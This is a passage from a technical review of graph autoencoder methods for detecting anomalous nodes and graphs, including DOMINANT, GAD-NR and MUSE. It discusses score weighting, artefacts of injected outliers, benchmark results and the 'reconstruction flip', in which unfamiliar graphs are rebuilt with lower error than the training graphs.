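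Without labelled outliers, it is hard to know which ranking is right. Comparing training losses doesn't help, because the loss depends on α. If the mean structure error is 3 and the mean feature error is 0.5, raising α from 0.5 to 1 lowers the loss from 1.75 to 0.5 even if the model hasn't changed. Liu and colleagues set α automatically from the standard deviations of the errors when they tested on artificial outliers. They report that this method balanced the errors poorly on real outliers, for which they tried α values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 instead.

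The choice of the weight α can apparently reverse which kind of outlier a detector finds more easily. Researchers usually test on structural outliers, which are nodes with unusually dense links among themselves, and contextual outliers, whose features differ from those of their neighbours. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Cora, DOMINANT reached an AUROC of 93.0% on structural outliers and 71.9% on contextual ones. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) kept the default weight in *Unsupervised Graph Outlier Detection* and got 69.6% on structural outliers and 91.3% on contextual ones. They also created the outliers with somewhat different settings, so α may not explain the whole reversal, but it is the most likely explanation.

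Huang and colleagues' remedy is to train a separate model for each type of outlier, standardise both scores and add them:

$$S(v_i)=\frac{s_i-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}+\frac{f_i-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}.$$

Here $s_i$ and $f_i$ are the node's structure and feature scores, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations over all nodes. If structure errors average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and feature errors average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, account A scores 3.5 and account B scores 3.1. This gives the same ranking as α = 0.88. Standardising is therefore a rule for choosing α. It is a sensible default, but it does not remove the effect of degree on the structure error. A few extreme hubs also raise $\sigma_s$, which reduces the weight of structure for every other node.

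### AnomalyDAE and GAD-NR

DOMINANT uses one code for both decoders, which creates the conflict described earlier between rebuilding links and rebuilding features. AnomalyDAE, from 2020, uses separate autoencoders for structure and features. Its structure encoder takes A and X as input and uses attention to learn how much to weight each neighbour. The feature decoder combines the codes from both encoders, so features that don't fit a node's position in the graph can still produce a large error.

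In Liu and colleagues' tests on Cora, AnomalyDAE did better than DOMINANT on contextual outliers (80.2% against 71.9%) but slightly worse on structural ones (90.2% against 93.0%). On the image network Flickr, it scored only 56.6% on structural outliers, where DOMINANT reached 96.3%.

Roy, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GAD-NR*, object to rebuilding individual links at all. An inner-product decoder pulls linked nodes together, which suits outliers that form a cluster. It is less suited to an account that sends phishing emails to people in many unrelated departments. GAD-NR instead uses a node's code to rebuild the node's own features, its degree and the distribution of its neighbours' features. The score is

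$$S(v_i)=\lambda_x\lVert h_i-\hat h_i\rVert^2+\lambda_d(d_i-\hat d_i)^2+\lambda_n\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathcal N(\mu_i,\Sigma_i)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(\bar\mu_i,\bar\Sigma_i)\big],$$

where $h_i$ holds the node's features, compressed if they are very long. The mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$ describe its neighbours' features, and the barred versions are the decoder's predictions.

The last term can help distinguish two accounts with the same features and number of neighbours. Suppose one account's neighbours all have the value 0, while the other's are split evenly between −1 and 1. Both sets average 0, so an encoder that averages gives the accounts the same code, and the decoder predicts the same spread for both. If most accounts have uniform neighbours, the account with mixed neighbours gets the larger error. In Roy and colleagues' tests, removing this term hurt GAD-NR's performance more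 than removing either of the others on all six datasets. On Cora, for example, AUROC fell from 87.6% to 76.5%.

The Gaussian is a deliberate simplification. An earlier model, NWR-GAE, was trained to match the neighbours' features one by one, and Roy and colleagues argue that a decoder this exact also learns to rebuild outliers. NWR-GAE was less accurate than the Gaussian model on all six datasets, though by only about a point on two of them. It was also slower to train, taking 51 seconds per epoch on Cora instead of 2.4.

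GAD-NR still has the degree problem. If the code carries little information about degree and the decoder predicts 6 for every node, the squared degree error is 1 for a node with 5 links and 8,836 for a node with 100. GAD-NR also requires choosing three weights instead of one.

Anyone who reimplements GAD-NR should also check the KL term. Roy and colleagues' printed formula inverts a ratio of determinants, and Liu and Dou's code has the same mistake. With a single feature, a true variance of 1 and a predicted variance of 2, the printed formula gives −0.60 instead of the correct 0.10, so this prediction scores better than a perfect one, which gets 0.

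### Smoothing towards the neighbours

All these detectors encode a node using its neighbours, which can help or hurt. Suppose every node has four neighbours and a single feature, which is 1 for one odd node and 0 for all the others. After one GCN layer without learned weights, the odd node and its four neighbours all have the code 0.2, so a decoder that works on each code separately must give all five the same output.

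If that output is 0.2, the odd node's feature error is 0.8 and each neighbour's is 0.2. Smoothing helps detect the odd node here, because the code loses its unusual feature value and the decoder can't restore it. But smoothing also raises the scores of the four ordinary neighbours. A milder outlier elsewhere in the graph, with a feature of 0.2, gets an error of only 0.16 and ranks below all four.

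An ordinary node can have the same error as a real outlier. An honest merchant whose four linked accounts are all fraudulent gets a code of 0.8 and an error of 0.8, and a lone fraudulent account among honest ones has the same error. Conversely, five fraudulent accounts linked only to one another all get a code of 1, which matches their features, so their feature error with the same decoder is zero.

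In OOD detection, the unfamiliar nodes may be a whole class, and reconstruction error may miss them because they can be easy to reconstruct. In a citation graph, for example, papers on a new topic tend to cite one another, so their neighbours' features help predict their own, and their similar codes make the links between them easy to reconstruct. If these papers were in the training graph, as they often are in node-level detection, the decoder has also been trained to reconstruct them. The tests described below mostly use scattered outliers and small groups, so good results there may not carry over to an unseen class.

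Smoothing also makes odd nodes harder to detect from the structure decoder's errors. An odd node has the same code as its neighbours, so their inner product is high and the decoder predicts the links between them, even though those links join very different nodes.

The effect of averaging changes when linked nodes are usually unlike. Say there are two kinds of node, each node has d neighbours, and a share h of them are of its own kind. One round of averaging multiplies the difference between the kinds by

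$$\frac{1+d(2h-1)}{d+1}.$$

With four neighbours, the factor is 1 when all of them are like the node, 0.2 when half are and −0.6 when none are. After two rounds, it is 1, 0.04 and 0.36. A feature decoder can learn to undo a reversed difference, but it can do little with one that has almost vanished. The feature error therefore works less well in mixed neighbourhoods than in consistently unlike ones, because ordinary nodes also get large errors.

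Networks whose nodes consistently link to unlike nodes are a serious problem for the structure error. Suppose buyers normally link only to sellers. The encoder gives similar codes to nodes of the same kind, but an inner-product decoder predicts links between nodes with similar codes, so it reconstructs the ordinary buyer-seller links badly. A buyer who links to other buyers is the outlier, but may get a lower structure error than everyone else.

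Using fewer layers limits the damage from smoothing and seems to have little effect on detection. Liu and colleagues found that DONE, which encodes only direct neighbours, detected structural outliers on Cora and Amazon about as well as DOMINANT, which uses nodes up to four steps away. Roy and colleagues also saw no clear gain from reconstructing more than the direct neighbours. Another option is to give the decoder access to the unsmoothed features, but that makes it easier for the model to copy its input.

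### Results on injected outliers

Real graphs with labelled outliers are scarce, so researchers inject artificial outliers into ordinary datasets. Liu and colleagues' benchmark, BOND, covers 14 detectors and nine real datasets, three of them with injected outliers. To create structural outliers, they pick random groups of nodes, link every pair within a group, and delete each of these links with a probability of 20%. To create contextual outliers, they draw a set of candidate nodes for each target node and replace the target's features with those of the candidate whose features are furthest from the target's.

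The table gives each detector's mean AUROC in per cent over 20 random combinations of settings, first for contextual outliers and then for structural ones. Averaging over settings is fair because nobody can tune these methods without labels. MLPAE is an autoencoder that uses only features, and GCNAE adds a GCN but still reconstructs only features. SCAN is an older clustering method that uses only links.

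| Detector | Cora | Amazon | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPAE | 88.9 / 52.5 | 98.6 / 49.0 | 94.4 / 50.0 |
| GCNAE | 88.9 / 52.5 | 98.6 / 49.0 | 88.7 / 50.0 |
| DOMINANT | 71.9 / 93.0 | 69.0 / 93.6 | 69.0 / 96.3 |
| AnomalyDAE | 80.2 / 90.2 | 88.2 / 85.5 | 80.0 / 56.6 |
| SCAN | 49.8 / 80.0 | 48.7 / 78.0 | 50.2 / 86.8 |

DOMINANT can find structural outliers because it reconstructs the adjacency matrix A; GCNAE, which has no structure decoder, scores close to chance on them. No method reaches 85% on both types of outlier on all three datasets, but AnomalyDAE does so on Amazon and DONE does on Flickr, so Liu and colleagues' statement that no method reaches 85% on both types is slightly too strong.

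The MLPAE results are suspicious because a contextual outlier is supposed to be odd in relation to its neighbours, yet MLPAE finds 98.6% of the correct pairings on Amazon without using the neighbours. Huang and colleagues explain that choosing the furthest candidate favours long feature vectors. If features mark which words a paper contains, and two papers share no words, the squared distance between them is their total number of words, so the furthest candidate is the paper with the most words. With 50 candidates, the length of the feature vector alone detected contextual outliers with an AUROC of about 98% on all four datasets they tested.

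The BOND results fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues drew 10 candidates on Cora, 20 on Flickr and 70 on Amazon, and MLPAE's AUROC rises in the same order, from 88.9% to 94.4% to 98.6%. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive.

Structural outliers have the same weakness. The usual procedure links all the nodes in a group of 15 to each other, so each injected node has at least 14 neighbours. In the citation networks used, Huang and colleagues count fewer than three links per node on average. BOND deletes a fifth of the new links, but an injected node on Cora still gains about seven, while the average paper has four.

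Huang and colleagues then built DegNorm, a detector that needs no training. It standardises each node's degree and the length of its feature vector, then adds the two. DegNorm beat all five neural detectors they compared it with on Cora and Citeseer, and it came close to the best of them on PubMed and Flickr. It did this even though the neural detectors had a considerable advantage, since Huang and colleagues stopped training them when AUROC on the labelled outliers peaked.

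### Injection without the clues

Huang and colleagues created structural outliers by replacing a node's neighbours with the same number of nodes from other classes, so that a detector could not use degree to find them. Their own detector, VGOD, scores structure by how much the neighbours' feature vectors vary after each is scaled to the same length, and uses a separate autoencoder for features. The table gives AUROC for both types of outlier under the standard injection, then for structural outliers alone after rewiring.

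| Detector | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DegNorm | 89.3 / – | 93.9 / – | 90.7 / – | 75.2 / – |
| DOMINANT | 81.3 / 83.8 | 82.5 / 77.0 | 80.0 / 85.3 | 74.4 / 91.7 |
| AnomalyDAE | 84.3 / 77.0 | 84.4 / 67.3 | 89.0 / 56.6 | 75.2 / 89.8 |
| CoLA | 87.9 / 65.8 | 88.6 / 74.3 | 92.1 / 75.2 | 75.3 / 63.2 |
| VGOD | 95.0 / 93.5 | 98.5 / 90.7 | 98.1 / 85.8 | 87.7 / 95.8 |

DOMINANT does surprisingly well on the rewired graphs, scoring between 77.0% and 91.7% even though it can't rely on degree there. Its structure error must therefore contain information about which nodes belong together, at least when linked nodes normally resemble each other. CoLA, which doesn't use reconstruction, scores higher than DOMINANT on all four datasets under the standard injection but lower on all four after rewiring.

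VGOD's lead deserves some caution because drawing neighbours from different classes produces the variation VGOD measures. On PubMed, it is only half a point ahead of DOMINANT. Huang and colleagues also suggest using fewer candidates for contextual outliers, or choosing them by cosine distance, which ignores length. Cosine distance removed the clue on some datasets but not all. Their most useful recommendation seems to be comparing every detector with DegNorm, because this takes almost no effort and works for any injection method.

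GAD-NR's tests on artificial outliers lack this comparison. Roy and colleagues add a third type, the joint-type outlier, by linking a node to many random others. They note that these nodes have high degrees, and GAD-NR has a term for degree. On Cora, GAD-NR scored 83.6% on structural and joint-type outliers together, only slightly above SCAN's 82.4%, so it is unclear how much the neighbour distribution contributed.

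### Results on natural outliers

BOND includes six datasets whose outliers were not injected, and results on them are much worse than on injected outliers. The table gives mean AUROC on five of the six. The GAD-NR figures come from Roy and colleagues, who ran one fixed group of settings five times. The other figures are BOND's averages over random settings, so the comparison probably favours GAD-NR.

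| | Weibo | Reddit | Disney | Books | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers / nodes | 868 / 8,405 | 366 / 10,984 | 6 / 124 | 28 / 1,418 | 5 / 13,533 |
| MLPAE | 82.1 | 50.6 | 49.2 | 42.5 | 73.1 |
| Radar | 98.9 | 54.9 | 51.8 | 52.8 | 80.8 |
| DOMINANT | 85.0 | 56.0 | 47.1 | 50.1 | 73.1 |
| AnomalyDAE | 91.5 | 55.7 | 48.8 | 62.2 | 54.3 |
| GAD-NR | 87.7 | 58.0 | 76.8 | 65.7 | 80.9 |

Enron has only five outliers, so moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by 20 points. Disney has six, so the same move lowers it by about 17 points. GAD-NR's large lead on Disney therefore depends on how it ranks six films, which high-school students labelled by majority vote. Roy and colleagues also report higher results for the same model elsewhere in their paper, with 80.6% instead of 65.7% on Books and 85.8% instead of 80.9% on Enron. They do not explain the difference.

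Weibo, a Chinese social network, is the one dataset where most methods do well. Its outliers are users with bursts of suspicious posts. Liu and colleagues found that the outliers' average feature similarity to their neighbours was 0.004, compared with 0.993 for ordinary users, and that their neighbourhoods were more tightly linked. These outliers happen to resemble the ones that researchers inject.

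Simple clues also work on Weibo, where DegNorm scores 89.3%, above DOMINANT's average. Huang and colleagues observed that the outliers don't have unusually high degrees, so feature length presumably accounts for most of that score. Nobody altered these users' features, so this isn't an artefact, but it means that a high score on Weibo doesn't show whether a detector has learned anything more complicated.

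A detector can also have a high AUROC on Weibo even when few of its highest-scoring nodes are outliers. Liu and colleagues took the 868 highest-scoring nodes from each detector and counted the real outliers among them. The share was 19.7% for DOMINANT, 67.6% for GCNAE and 86.4% for Radar, compared with about 10% for random selection. GCNAE has no structure decoder, so DOMINANT's may be what gives high scores to ordinary users with many links, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

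Radar, the best method on Weibo, dates from 2017 and has no neural network. It also scores a node by its reconstruction error, so its success supports that way of scoring, though not graph autoencoders. Huang and colleagues report 97.7% for VGOD on Weibo and call it the best result, but they didn't include Radar. They also compared VGOD with the highest BOND scores of DOMINANT and AnomalyDAE instead of the averages, which favoured those two.

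The sixth dataset, DGraph, has 3.7 million accounts at a lending company, and the outliers are borrowers with overdue loans. DOMINANT and AnomalyDAE ran out of memory, as methods that reconstruct every pair of nodes tend to do. Three other detectors that score by reconstruction error finished, but they reconstructed overdue borrowers better than reliable ones and so ranked the accounts backwards. MLPAE got 37.0%, GCNAE 40.9%, and CONAD, which adds contrastive training to DOMINANT's decoders, 34.7%. Isolation forest, which uses only node features and no reconstruction, reached 60.9%.

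DOMINANT also performs poorly on other datasets. Qiao and colleagues list its AUROC on eight datasets with genuine anomalies. The values range from 29.6% to 69.4%, and two are below 50%.

### Rival methods

*Anomaly Detection on Attributed Networks via Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) introduced CoLA and criticises reconstruction because its training objective is not directly related to detecting anomalies. CoLA samples small neighbourhoods with random walks and trains a network to recognise whether a node belongs with a given neighbourhood. A poor match counts as evidence of an anomaly. This approach is closer than reconstruction to the definition of a contextual outlier, but it still assumes that the outliers of interest do not fit their neighbourhoods.

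The criticism looks justified on the standard injected datasets. Qiao and colleagues list 80.8% for DOMINANT on PubMed, 95.1% for CoLA and 96.7% for SL-GAD, which combines contrastive training with reconstruction. On Cora the figures are 81.5%, 87.8% and 91.3%. But degree and feature length can largely solve these tests, and CoLA's lead over DOMINANT disappeared when Huang and colleagues rewired the graphs.

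CoLA's results on natural outliers are mixed. It scored 60.3% on Reddit, ahead of SL-GAD (56.7%) and DOMINANT (56.0%), but only 74.8% on Weibo in Huang and colleagues' test. It is also much slower than DOMINANT because it samples many neighbourhoods for each node. Scoring Cora on an ordinary processor took CoLA 413 seconds and DOMINANT 0.1 seconds.

Reddit is probably the hardest of these datasets to improve results on without labels. Its outliers are users the platform banned, and Liu and colleagues found that they resemble their neighbours about as much as other users do. None of the 14 methods in BOND exceeded 60.4% under any settings, whereas a detector trained on examples of banned users had reached 74.6%. So the data contain some information about who was banned, but the banned users aren't the ones who stand out most from the rest of the graph.

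## Scoring whole graphs, and when the score reverses

A graph autoencoder produces an error for every node pair and every node, and a graph-level detector must reduce them all to one number. Most detectors take the mean:

$$S(G)=\frac{1-\alpha}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\ell_A(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i\ell_X(x_i,\hat x_i).$$

Here $\ell_A$ is the error on one entry of the adjacency matrix, such as its cross-entropy, and $\ell_X$ is the error on one node's features.

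Averaging the error over a whole graph can hide an unusual part of it. In the ethanol example, the hydrocarbon model's feature error was 1.27 for the oxygen and 0.14 for each carbon, so the molecule's mean is 0.52. An alcohol with 20 carbons and one oxygen has a mean of only 0.19, close to the 0.14 of a pure hydrocarbon. Very different graphs can also have almost the same mean. Kim and colleagues show two graphs with very different numbers of edges whose mean errors under the same autoencoder were 0.6622 and 0.6627.

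Worse, the mean reconstruction error can be lower for unfamiliar graphs than for the training graphs, which Kim and colleagues call a reconstruction flip. They argue that it tends to occur when both sets of graphs share a main pattern that is stronger in the unfamiliar ones, and tends not to occur when their main patterns differ.

### Four pairings of synthetic graphs

Kim and colleagues tested this on two kinds of ten-node graph. The community graphs have two groups of five nodes. An edge joins two nodes in the same group with probability (1 + τ)/2 and two nodes in different groups with probability (1 − τ)/2, so τ sets the strength of the community pattern. (This τ is unrelated to the detection threshold and the edge-weight exponent, which use the same symbol.) The probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 when τ = 0.4, and 0.9 and 0.1 when τ = 0.8.

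The other kind is a cycle. The clean version is a ring of ten nodes. The noisy version is a ring of nine, with the tenth node attached to it by a single edge. The nodes have fixed numbers, so there are 20 different noisy cycles.

They trained GAE with a GIN encoder for 200 epochs on either 500 community graphs or half of the noisy cycles, then compared its mean errors on the training graphs and on unseen graphs.

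| Training graphs | Unseen graphs | Lower error |
|---|---|---|
| Communities, τ = 0.4 | Communities, τ = 0.8 | Unseen |
| Noisy cycles | Clean cycle | Unseen |
| Communities, τ = 0.4 | Noisy cycles | Training |
| Noisy cycles | Communities, τ = 0.4 | Training |

Cross-entropy and squared error gave the same four outcomes. In the last two pairings, the training graphs had the lower error only after some epochs. An autoencoder that rebuilds X instead of A behaved the same way, with either squared or cosine error, so the flip isn't limited to inner-product decoders.

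These tests are easier than real detection because each node's feature vector identifies it uniquely and the same five nodes always form a group. The model can therefore learn a fixed template of which pairs are usually linked. Atoms in a molecule have no such identifiers, so a model for molecules has to recognise patterns wherever they occur.

### Irreducible error

A calculation with an idealised decoder shows why a stronger pattern is easier to rebuild. Suppose the decoder has learned the training probabilities exactly. It outputs 0.7 for every pair within a group and 0.3 for every pair between groups, whatever graph it receives. Its expected cross-entropy per pair is

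$$-0.7\ln 0.7-0.3\ln 0.3=0.611$$

on the training graphs, and

$$-0.9\ln 0.7-0.1\ln 0.3=0.441$$

on unseen graphs with link probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Pairs between groups give the same values by symmetry. The decoder's probabilities are exactly right for the training graphs and wrong for the unseen ones, yet the unseen ones have the lower error.

This happens because the error has two parts. If q is the true probability of an edge and p is the predicted one, then

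$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p),\qquad H(q)=-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

The first part, H(q), is the irreducible error. It remains even when the prediction is the true probability, because individual edges are random. The second part is zero when p = q and grows as the prediction gets worse, so only this part measures unfamiliarity.

The training graphs have an error of 0.611, all of it irreducible. The unseen graphs have a lower irreducible error, 0.325, because their edges are more predictable. The wrong probabilities for these unfamiliar graphs add 0.116, but the total, 0.441, is still lower than the error on the training graphs. With ten-node graphs, the mean error would have an AUROC of about 1%.

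The detector works if the two populations swap roles. A decoder trained on the stronger pattern outputs 0.9 and 0.1. Its error is 0.325 on its training graphs and 0.765 on graphs with the weaker pattern, and the AUROC is about 99%. Both decoders rank graphs by how many pairs break the pattern, so the ranking is the same whichever population is used for training.

The score reverses on the clean cycle for a similar reason. Each noisy cycle is the clean cycle with one edge missing and one extra edge between nodes two steps apart. Across all 20 noisy cycles, each edge of the clean cycle is present 90% of the time and each possible extra edge 10% of the time. A decoder that outputs these averages makes two large mistakes on every noisy cycle, for a mean error of 0.144 over the 45 node pairs. It makes no large mistakes on the clean cycle, where the mean error is 0.047. The clean cycle gets the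 lower error even though it is never in the training set, because every training graph is a small variation on it.

The claim that a different pattern prevents the flip looks less secure in this kind of calculation. The community decoder's mean error is 0.628 on noisy cycles and 0.611 on its own training graphs, a gap smaller than the variation of about 0.06 from one training graph to the next. The gap is large when the cycle decoder scores community graphs, because about ten of a community graph's roughly 21 edges join pairs of nodes that no noisy cycle links.

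Unlike the idealised decoder, a real autoencoder encodes the graph before rebuilding it. Its code can store some individual edges as well as the general pattern, and a longer code can store more of them. The irreducible part of the error therefore depends on the model as well as the graphs. Subtracting this part would correct the score, but estimating it for an unfamiliar graph requires knowing how predictable that graph's population is.

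### What the two theorems prove

Kim and colleagues also prove two theorems about community graphs. They use a much simpler autoencoder with one linear layer and no sigmoid:

$$\hat A=AXW(AXW)^{\top}.$$

Both X and the starting weights W are the identity matrix, and the loss is the squared error summed over all entries. The theorems describe one gradient step, with a sufficiently small learning rate, on the expected loss for training graphs of strength $\tau_1$.

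The first theorem is that, for graphs with at least 12 nodes, this step also lowers the expected loss on graphs of any other strength $\tau_2$ above zero. Learning a weak community pattern thus helps the model rebuild community graphs of any strength, including ones unlike those in the training set.

The second theorem requires at least 34 nodes, $\tau_1$ of at most 0.98, and $\tau_2$ at least 0.02 above $\tau_1$. Under those conditions, the expected loss falls more on the unseen graphs than on the training graphs.

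Neither theorem covers the ten-node graphs of the experiments. A more important limit is that the second theorem compares how far the losses fall, not where they end up. For large graphs, the expected starting loss and the fall after one step are approximately

$$L_0(\tau_2)\approx\Big(\frac n2\Big)^4(1+\tau_2^4),\qquad \text{fall}\propto 1+\tau_1^4\tau_2^4 .$$

With $\tau_1$ = 0.4, graphs of strength 0.8 start with a loss about 37% higher than that of the training graphs, and their loss falls by only about 1% more, so they are still harder to rebuild after one small step. The theorem is compatible with a flip later in training but doesn't prove that one occurs. The experiments and the argument from irreducible error are better evidence for a flip.

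### Reversals on real data

Swapping the normal and anomalous classes in a class-based test, such as UB-GOLD's on AIDS, gives a second test on the same graphs. Kim and colleagues report both directions for ten datasets, and the table shows the AUROC on five of them. The first figure is with class 1 as normal, and the second is with class 0 as normal.

| Detector | AIDS | DD | Protein | Reddit | ER |
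|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 99.9 / 72.2 | 67.8 / 61.6 | 76.7 / 45.8 | 86.3 / 63.2 | 60.2 / 59.8 |
| GraphMAE | 90.2 / 93.3 | 50.4 / 63.0 | 62.5 / 58.5 | 74.0 / 71.3 | 65.4 / 39.0 |
| DOMINANT | 71.1 / 90.1 | 44.5 / 84.0 | 43.5 / 68.3 | 34.8 / 82.3 | 66.8 / 50.5 |
| GLADC | 98.0 / 4.7 | 74.7 / 29.5 | 60.5 / 40.9 | 83.3 / 21.1 | 39.8 / 65.7 |
| GLocalKD | 97.5 / 4.9 | 69.6 / 25.9 | 62.5 / 38.8 | 79.0 / 20.5 | 41.0 / 67.8 |
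| MUSE | 100.0 / 99.3 | 81.0 / 79.9 | 78.7 / 78.0 | 84.7 / 72.1 | 67.6 / 68.2 |

GLADC combines reconstruction with contrastive training. GLocalKD trains one network to predict another's output and does no reconstruction. Reddit here is a collection of discussion threads, not the network with banned users. ER is a set of molecules tested for toxicity.

Kim and colleagues present GAE's 45.8% on Protein as a reconstruction flip in real data. (Their text cites the wrong table for this figure.) They explain that nodes with the same features tend to link in both classes of protein, but that this tendency is stronger among the anomalies, which matches their account of the synthetic graphs. The result is weak evidence of a flip because its standard deviation over five trials is 9.1 points, which puts chance less than half a standard deviation away, and because it is the only one of GAE's 20 results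 below 50%.

GraphMAE's score on ER is a clearer case. With class 0 as normal, it was 39.0%, with a standard deviation of only 2.6 points. GLADC's reversals are even larger, though they may have another cause.

Most papers would report only the average of the two directions. On Protein, GAE is fairly good in one direction and useless in the other, but its average of 61.3% makes it look like a mediocre detector. On AIDS, GLADC's score separates the two classes almost perfectly, but it ranks the same class as more anomalous in both tests, so its average is 51.4%, which looks like guessing.

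Adding the two figures gives a simple check of whether training affects how a detector ranks graphs. If it had no effect, swapping the classes would turn an AUROC of a into 100 − a, and the two would add up to about 100. GLADC's add up to 102.7 on AIDS and 104.4 on Reddit, so it ranked the graphs in much the same order whichever class it learned from. This can result from reconstruction flip, as in the idealised example, or from any score that mostly follows a simple property of the graph. Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, found that the number of nodes alone reaches at least 99.2% on every split of AIDS. GLocalKD's results are almost the same as GLADC's, which also suggests that reconstruction isn't the cause there.

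Researchers knew of reversals like these before anyone described the reconstruction flip. Kim and colleagues report that Zhao and Akoglu had observed several detectors doing worse than random guessing on some of these two-way tests. Most of the detectors used graph kernels, which measure how similar two graphs are, for instance by comparing the small substructures they contain. Zhao and Akoglu's work did not cover autoencoders.

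Zhao and Akoglu used the term "performance flip". *Raising the Bar in Graph-level Anomaly Detection* (2022), which introduced OCGTL, defines it as doing worse than random on at least one choice of normal class. By that definition, GLADC flips on eight of the ten datasets in Kim and colleagues' tables, DOMINANT on four, GAE and GraphMAE on one each, and OCGTL and MUSE on none. A reconstruction flip is one possible cause of a performance flip.

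A programming mistake can also push AUROC far below 50%. Lu and Yan found that UB-GOLD's code used the GraphDE detector's output as an anomaly score, even though that output is the probability that a graph is normal. On DHFR with class 0 as anomalous, SIGNET scored 18.1% in Kim and colleagues' test but 72.3% in Lu and Yan's. A difference that large probably comes from the code or settings, not from the molecules. An AUROC far below 50% is therefore a reason to check the sign of the score before looking for a flip.

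Reversing the score doesn't solve the problem, because it would raise GLADC's result on AIDS from 4.7% to 95.3% in one direction but lower it from 98.0% to 2.0% in the other. Without labelled anomalies, the training graphs aren't enough to tell which direction applies.

### MUSE

Kim and colleagues designed MUSE to use the errors without assuming that anomalies have large ones. It trains the autoencoder described earlier, with its two decoders and dropped edges. Then it summarises each graph's errors in four numbers:

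$$e(G)=\big[\mathrm{mean}(L_X),\ \mathrm{sd}(L_X),\ \mathrm{mean}(L_A),\ \mathrm{sd}(L_A)\big],$$

where $L_X$ is the list of feature errors on the graph's nodes and $L_A$ the list of structure errors on its node pairs. A separate one-class classifier, which learns only from the summaries of normal graphs, then decides whether a new summary is unusual.

An unusually low reconstruction error can also indicate an anomaly. In the idealised community example, the training graphs have mean errors around 0.611, with a standard deviation of about 0.058. An unseen graph with an error of 0.441 is about three standard deviations below them. A detector that flags only large errors accepts this graph, but one that measures distance from the usual error flags it.

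The standard deviation helps detect a few unusual nodes among many ordinary ones. In a pure hydrocarbon, every carbon has the same feature error, so the standard deviation is 0. In the alcohol with 20 carbons and one oxygen, the mean rises only from 0.14 to 0.19, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.24.

For the classifier, Kim and colleagues use a second autoencoder, an ordinary neural network that rebuilds the four numbers. The anomaly score is equivalent to

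$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{4}\Big(\frac{e_k-\hat e_k}{w_k}\Big)^2},$$

where $w_k$ is the standard deviation of the k-th number over the training graphs. Dividing by it stops the numbers with the largest scale from dominating the score.

This choice of classifier is odd because it relies on the same assumption that caused the original problem. The second autoencoder has at least 32 hidden units for an input of four numbers, which is ample capacity to copy its input. If it does, a graph with an unusually low error still gets a small score. The length of training therefore probably matters a great deal.

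Using the plain distance from the average training summary would avoid that risk, but the score could still reverse if the normal graphs vary widely and the OOD graphs are all close to that average. Suppose the training graphs have mean errors spread from 0.4 to 0.8, and every OOD graph has an error of 0.6. The OOD graphs then look more typical than most normal graphs.

Lu and Yan found a reversal of this kind in a detector without an autoencoder. It counts small connected subgraphs and measures how far a graph's counts are above or below those of the training graphs. With BZR molecules as normal and COX2 molecules as OOD, its AUROC was 20.9%. The COX2 molecules were closer to the centre of the BZR training data than new BZR molecules were.

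### Results on ten datasets

Kim and colleagues compared MUSE with 13 other methods and four reduced versions of itself. MUSE had the best average rank, 2.2 out of 18. The table gives the AUROC averaged over both directions for GAE, OCGTL, two of the reduced versions and full MUSE. GAE uses the mean structure error directly as its score.

| Dataset | GAE | OCGTL | MUSE, means only | MUSE, standard deviations only | MUSE |
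|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 86.2 | 95.3 | 98.7 | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| BZR | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 66.3 | 69.5 |
| DD | 64.7 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 78.6 | 80.5 |
| DHFR | 56.5 | 66.5 | 62.9 | 60.1 | 63.8 |
| ER | 60.0 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 62.0 | 67.9 |
| IMDB | 63.8 | 65.8 | 70.7 | 66.2 | 69.2 |
| MUTAG | 63.2 | 64.9 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 67.5 |
| NCI1 | 62.5 | 61.2 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 71.1 |
| Protein | 61.3 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 68.1 | 78.4 |
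| Reddit | 74.8 | 69.0 | 70.5 | 73.2 | 78.4 |

MUSE beats GAE on all ten datasets, and much of the gain seems to come from treating low errors as suspicious too. On Protein with class 0 as normal, GAE scored 45.8%, while the version of MUSE with only the two means reached 71.0%. MUSE also rebuilds features and weights the edges differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring. A fairer test would apply both kinds of scoring to MUSE's own mean structure error, but Kim and colleagues don't report one.

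Adding the standard deviations to the means raises the AUROC on eight of the ten datasets and lowers it slightly on BZR and IMDB. The gain is almost eight points on Reddit and about six on DD and NCI1. Structure errors are more useful than feature errors on every dataset except BZR.

OCGTL outperforms MUSE on DHFR, and several methods outperform it on BZR, including DOMINANT with 76.2%. The standard deviations on these two datasets are large (8.6 and 12.6 points for MUSE), so the order could easily change with other data splits.

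As on Weibo, the AUROC may not show how few anomalies are at the top of the ranking. On Reddit, MUSE has a higher AUROC than GLAM, another graph-level detector (78.4% against 75.6%). But among the ten graphs each method ranked highest, MUSE found an average of 5.9 anomalies and GLAM found 8.4, so GLAM would be the better choice on Reddit for someone who can only inspect a few graphs.

### MUSE without labelled anomalies

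All of these results depend on the labelled anomalies that Kim and colleagues used for tuning. They kept those graphs out of the test set and tuned the rival methods the same way, so the comparison is fair. But it shows how well MUSE works for someone who already has examples of the anomalies they want to detect, and many users of a novelty detector don't have any.

Lu and Yan tested MUSE on nine datasets without using anomalies to decide when to stop training. They saved several checkpoints during training and chose the one with the lowest mean anomaly score on held-out normal graphs. For comparison, they also chose the checkpoint with the highest test AUROC, which gives an optimistic upper limit. The table shows mean AUROC over the nine datasets. The first two columns use each method's published settings, many of which rely on labels, and the third uses the default settings in its code.

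| Detector | Checkpoint chosen with test labels | Checkpoint chosen without labels | Default settings, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGNET | 74.7 | 71.6 | 69.3 |
| OCGTL | 72.1 | 68.8 | 60.1 |
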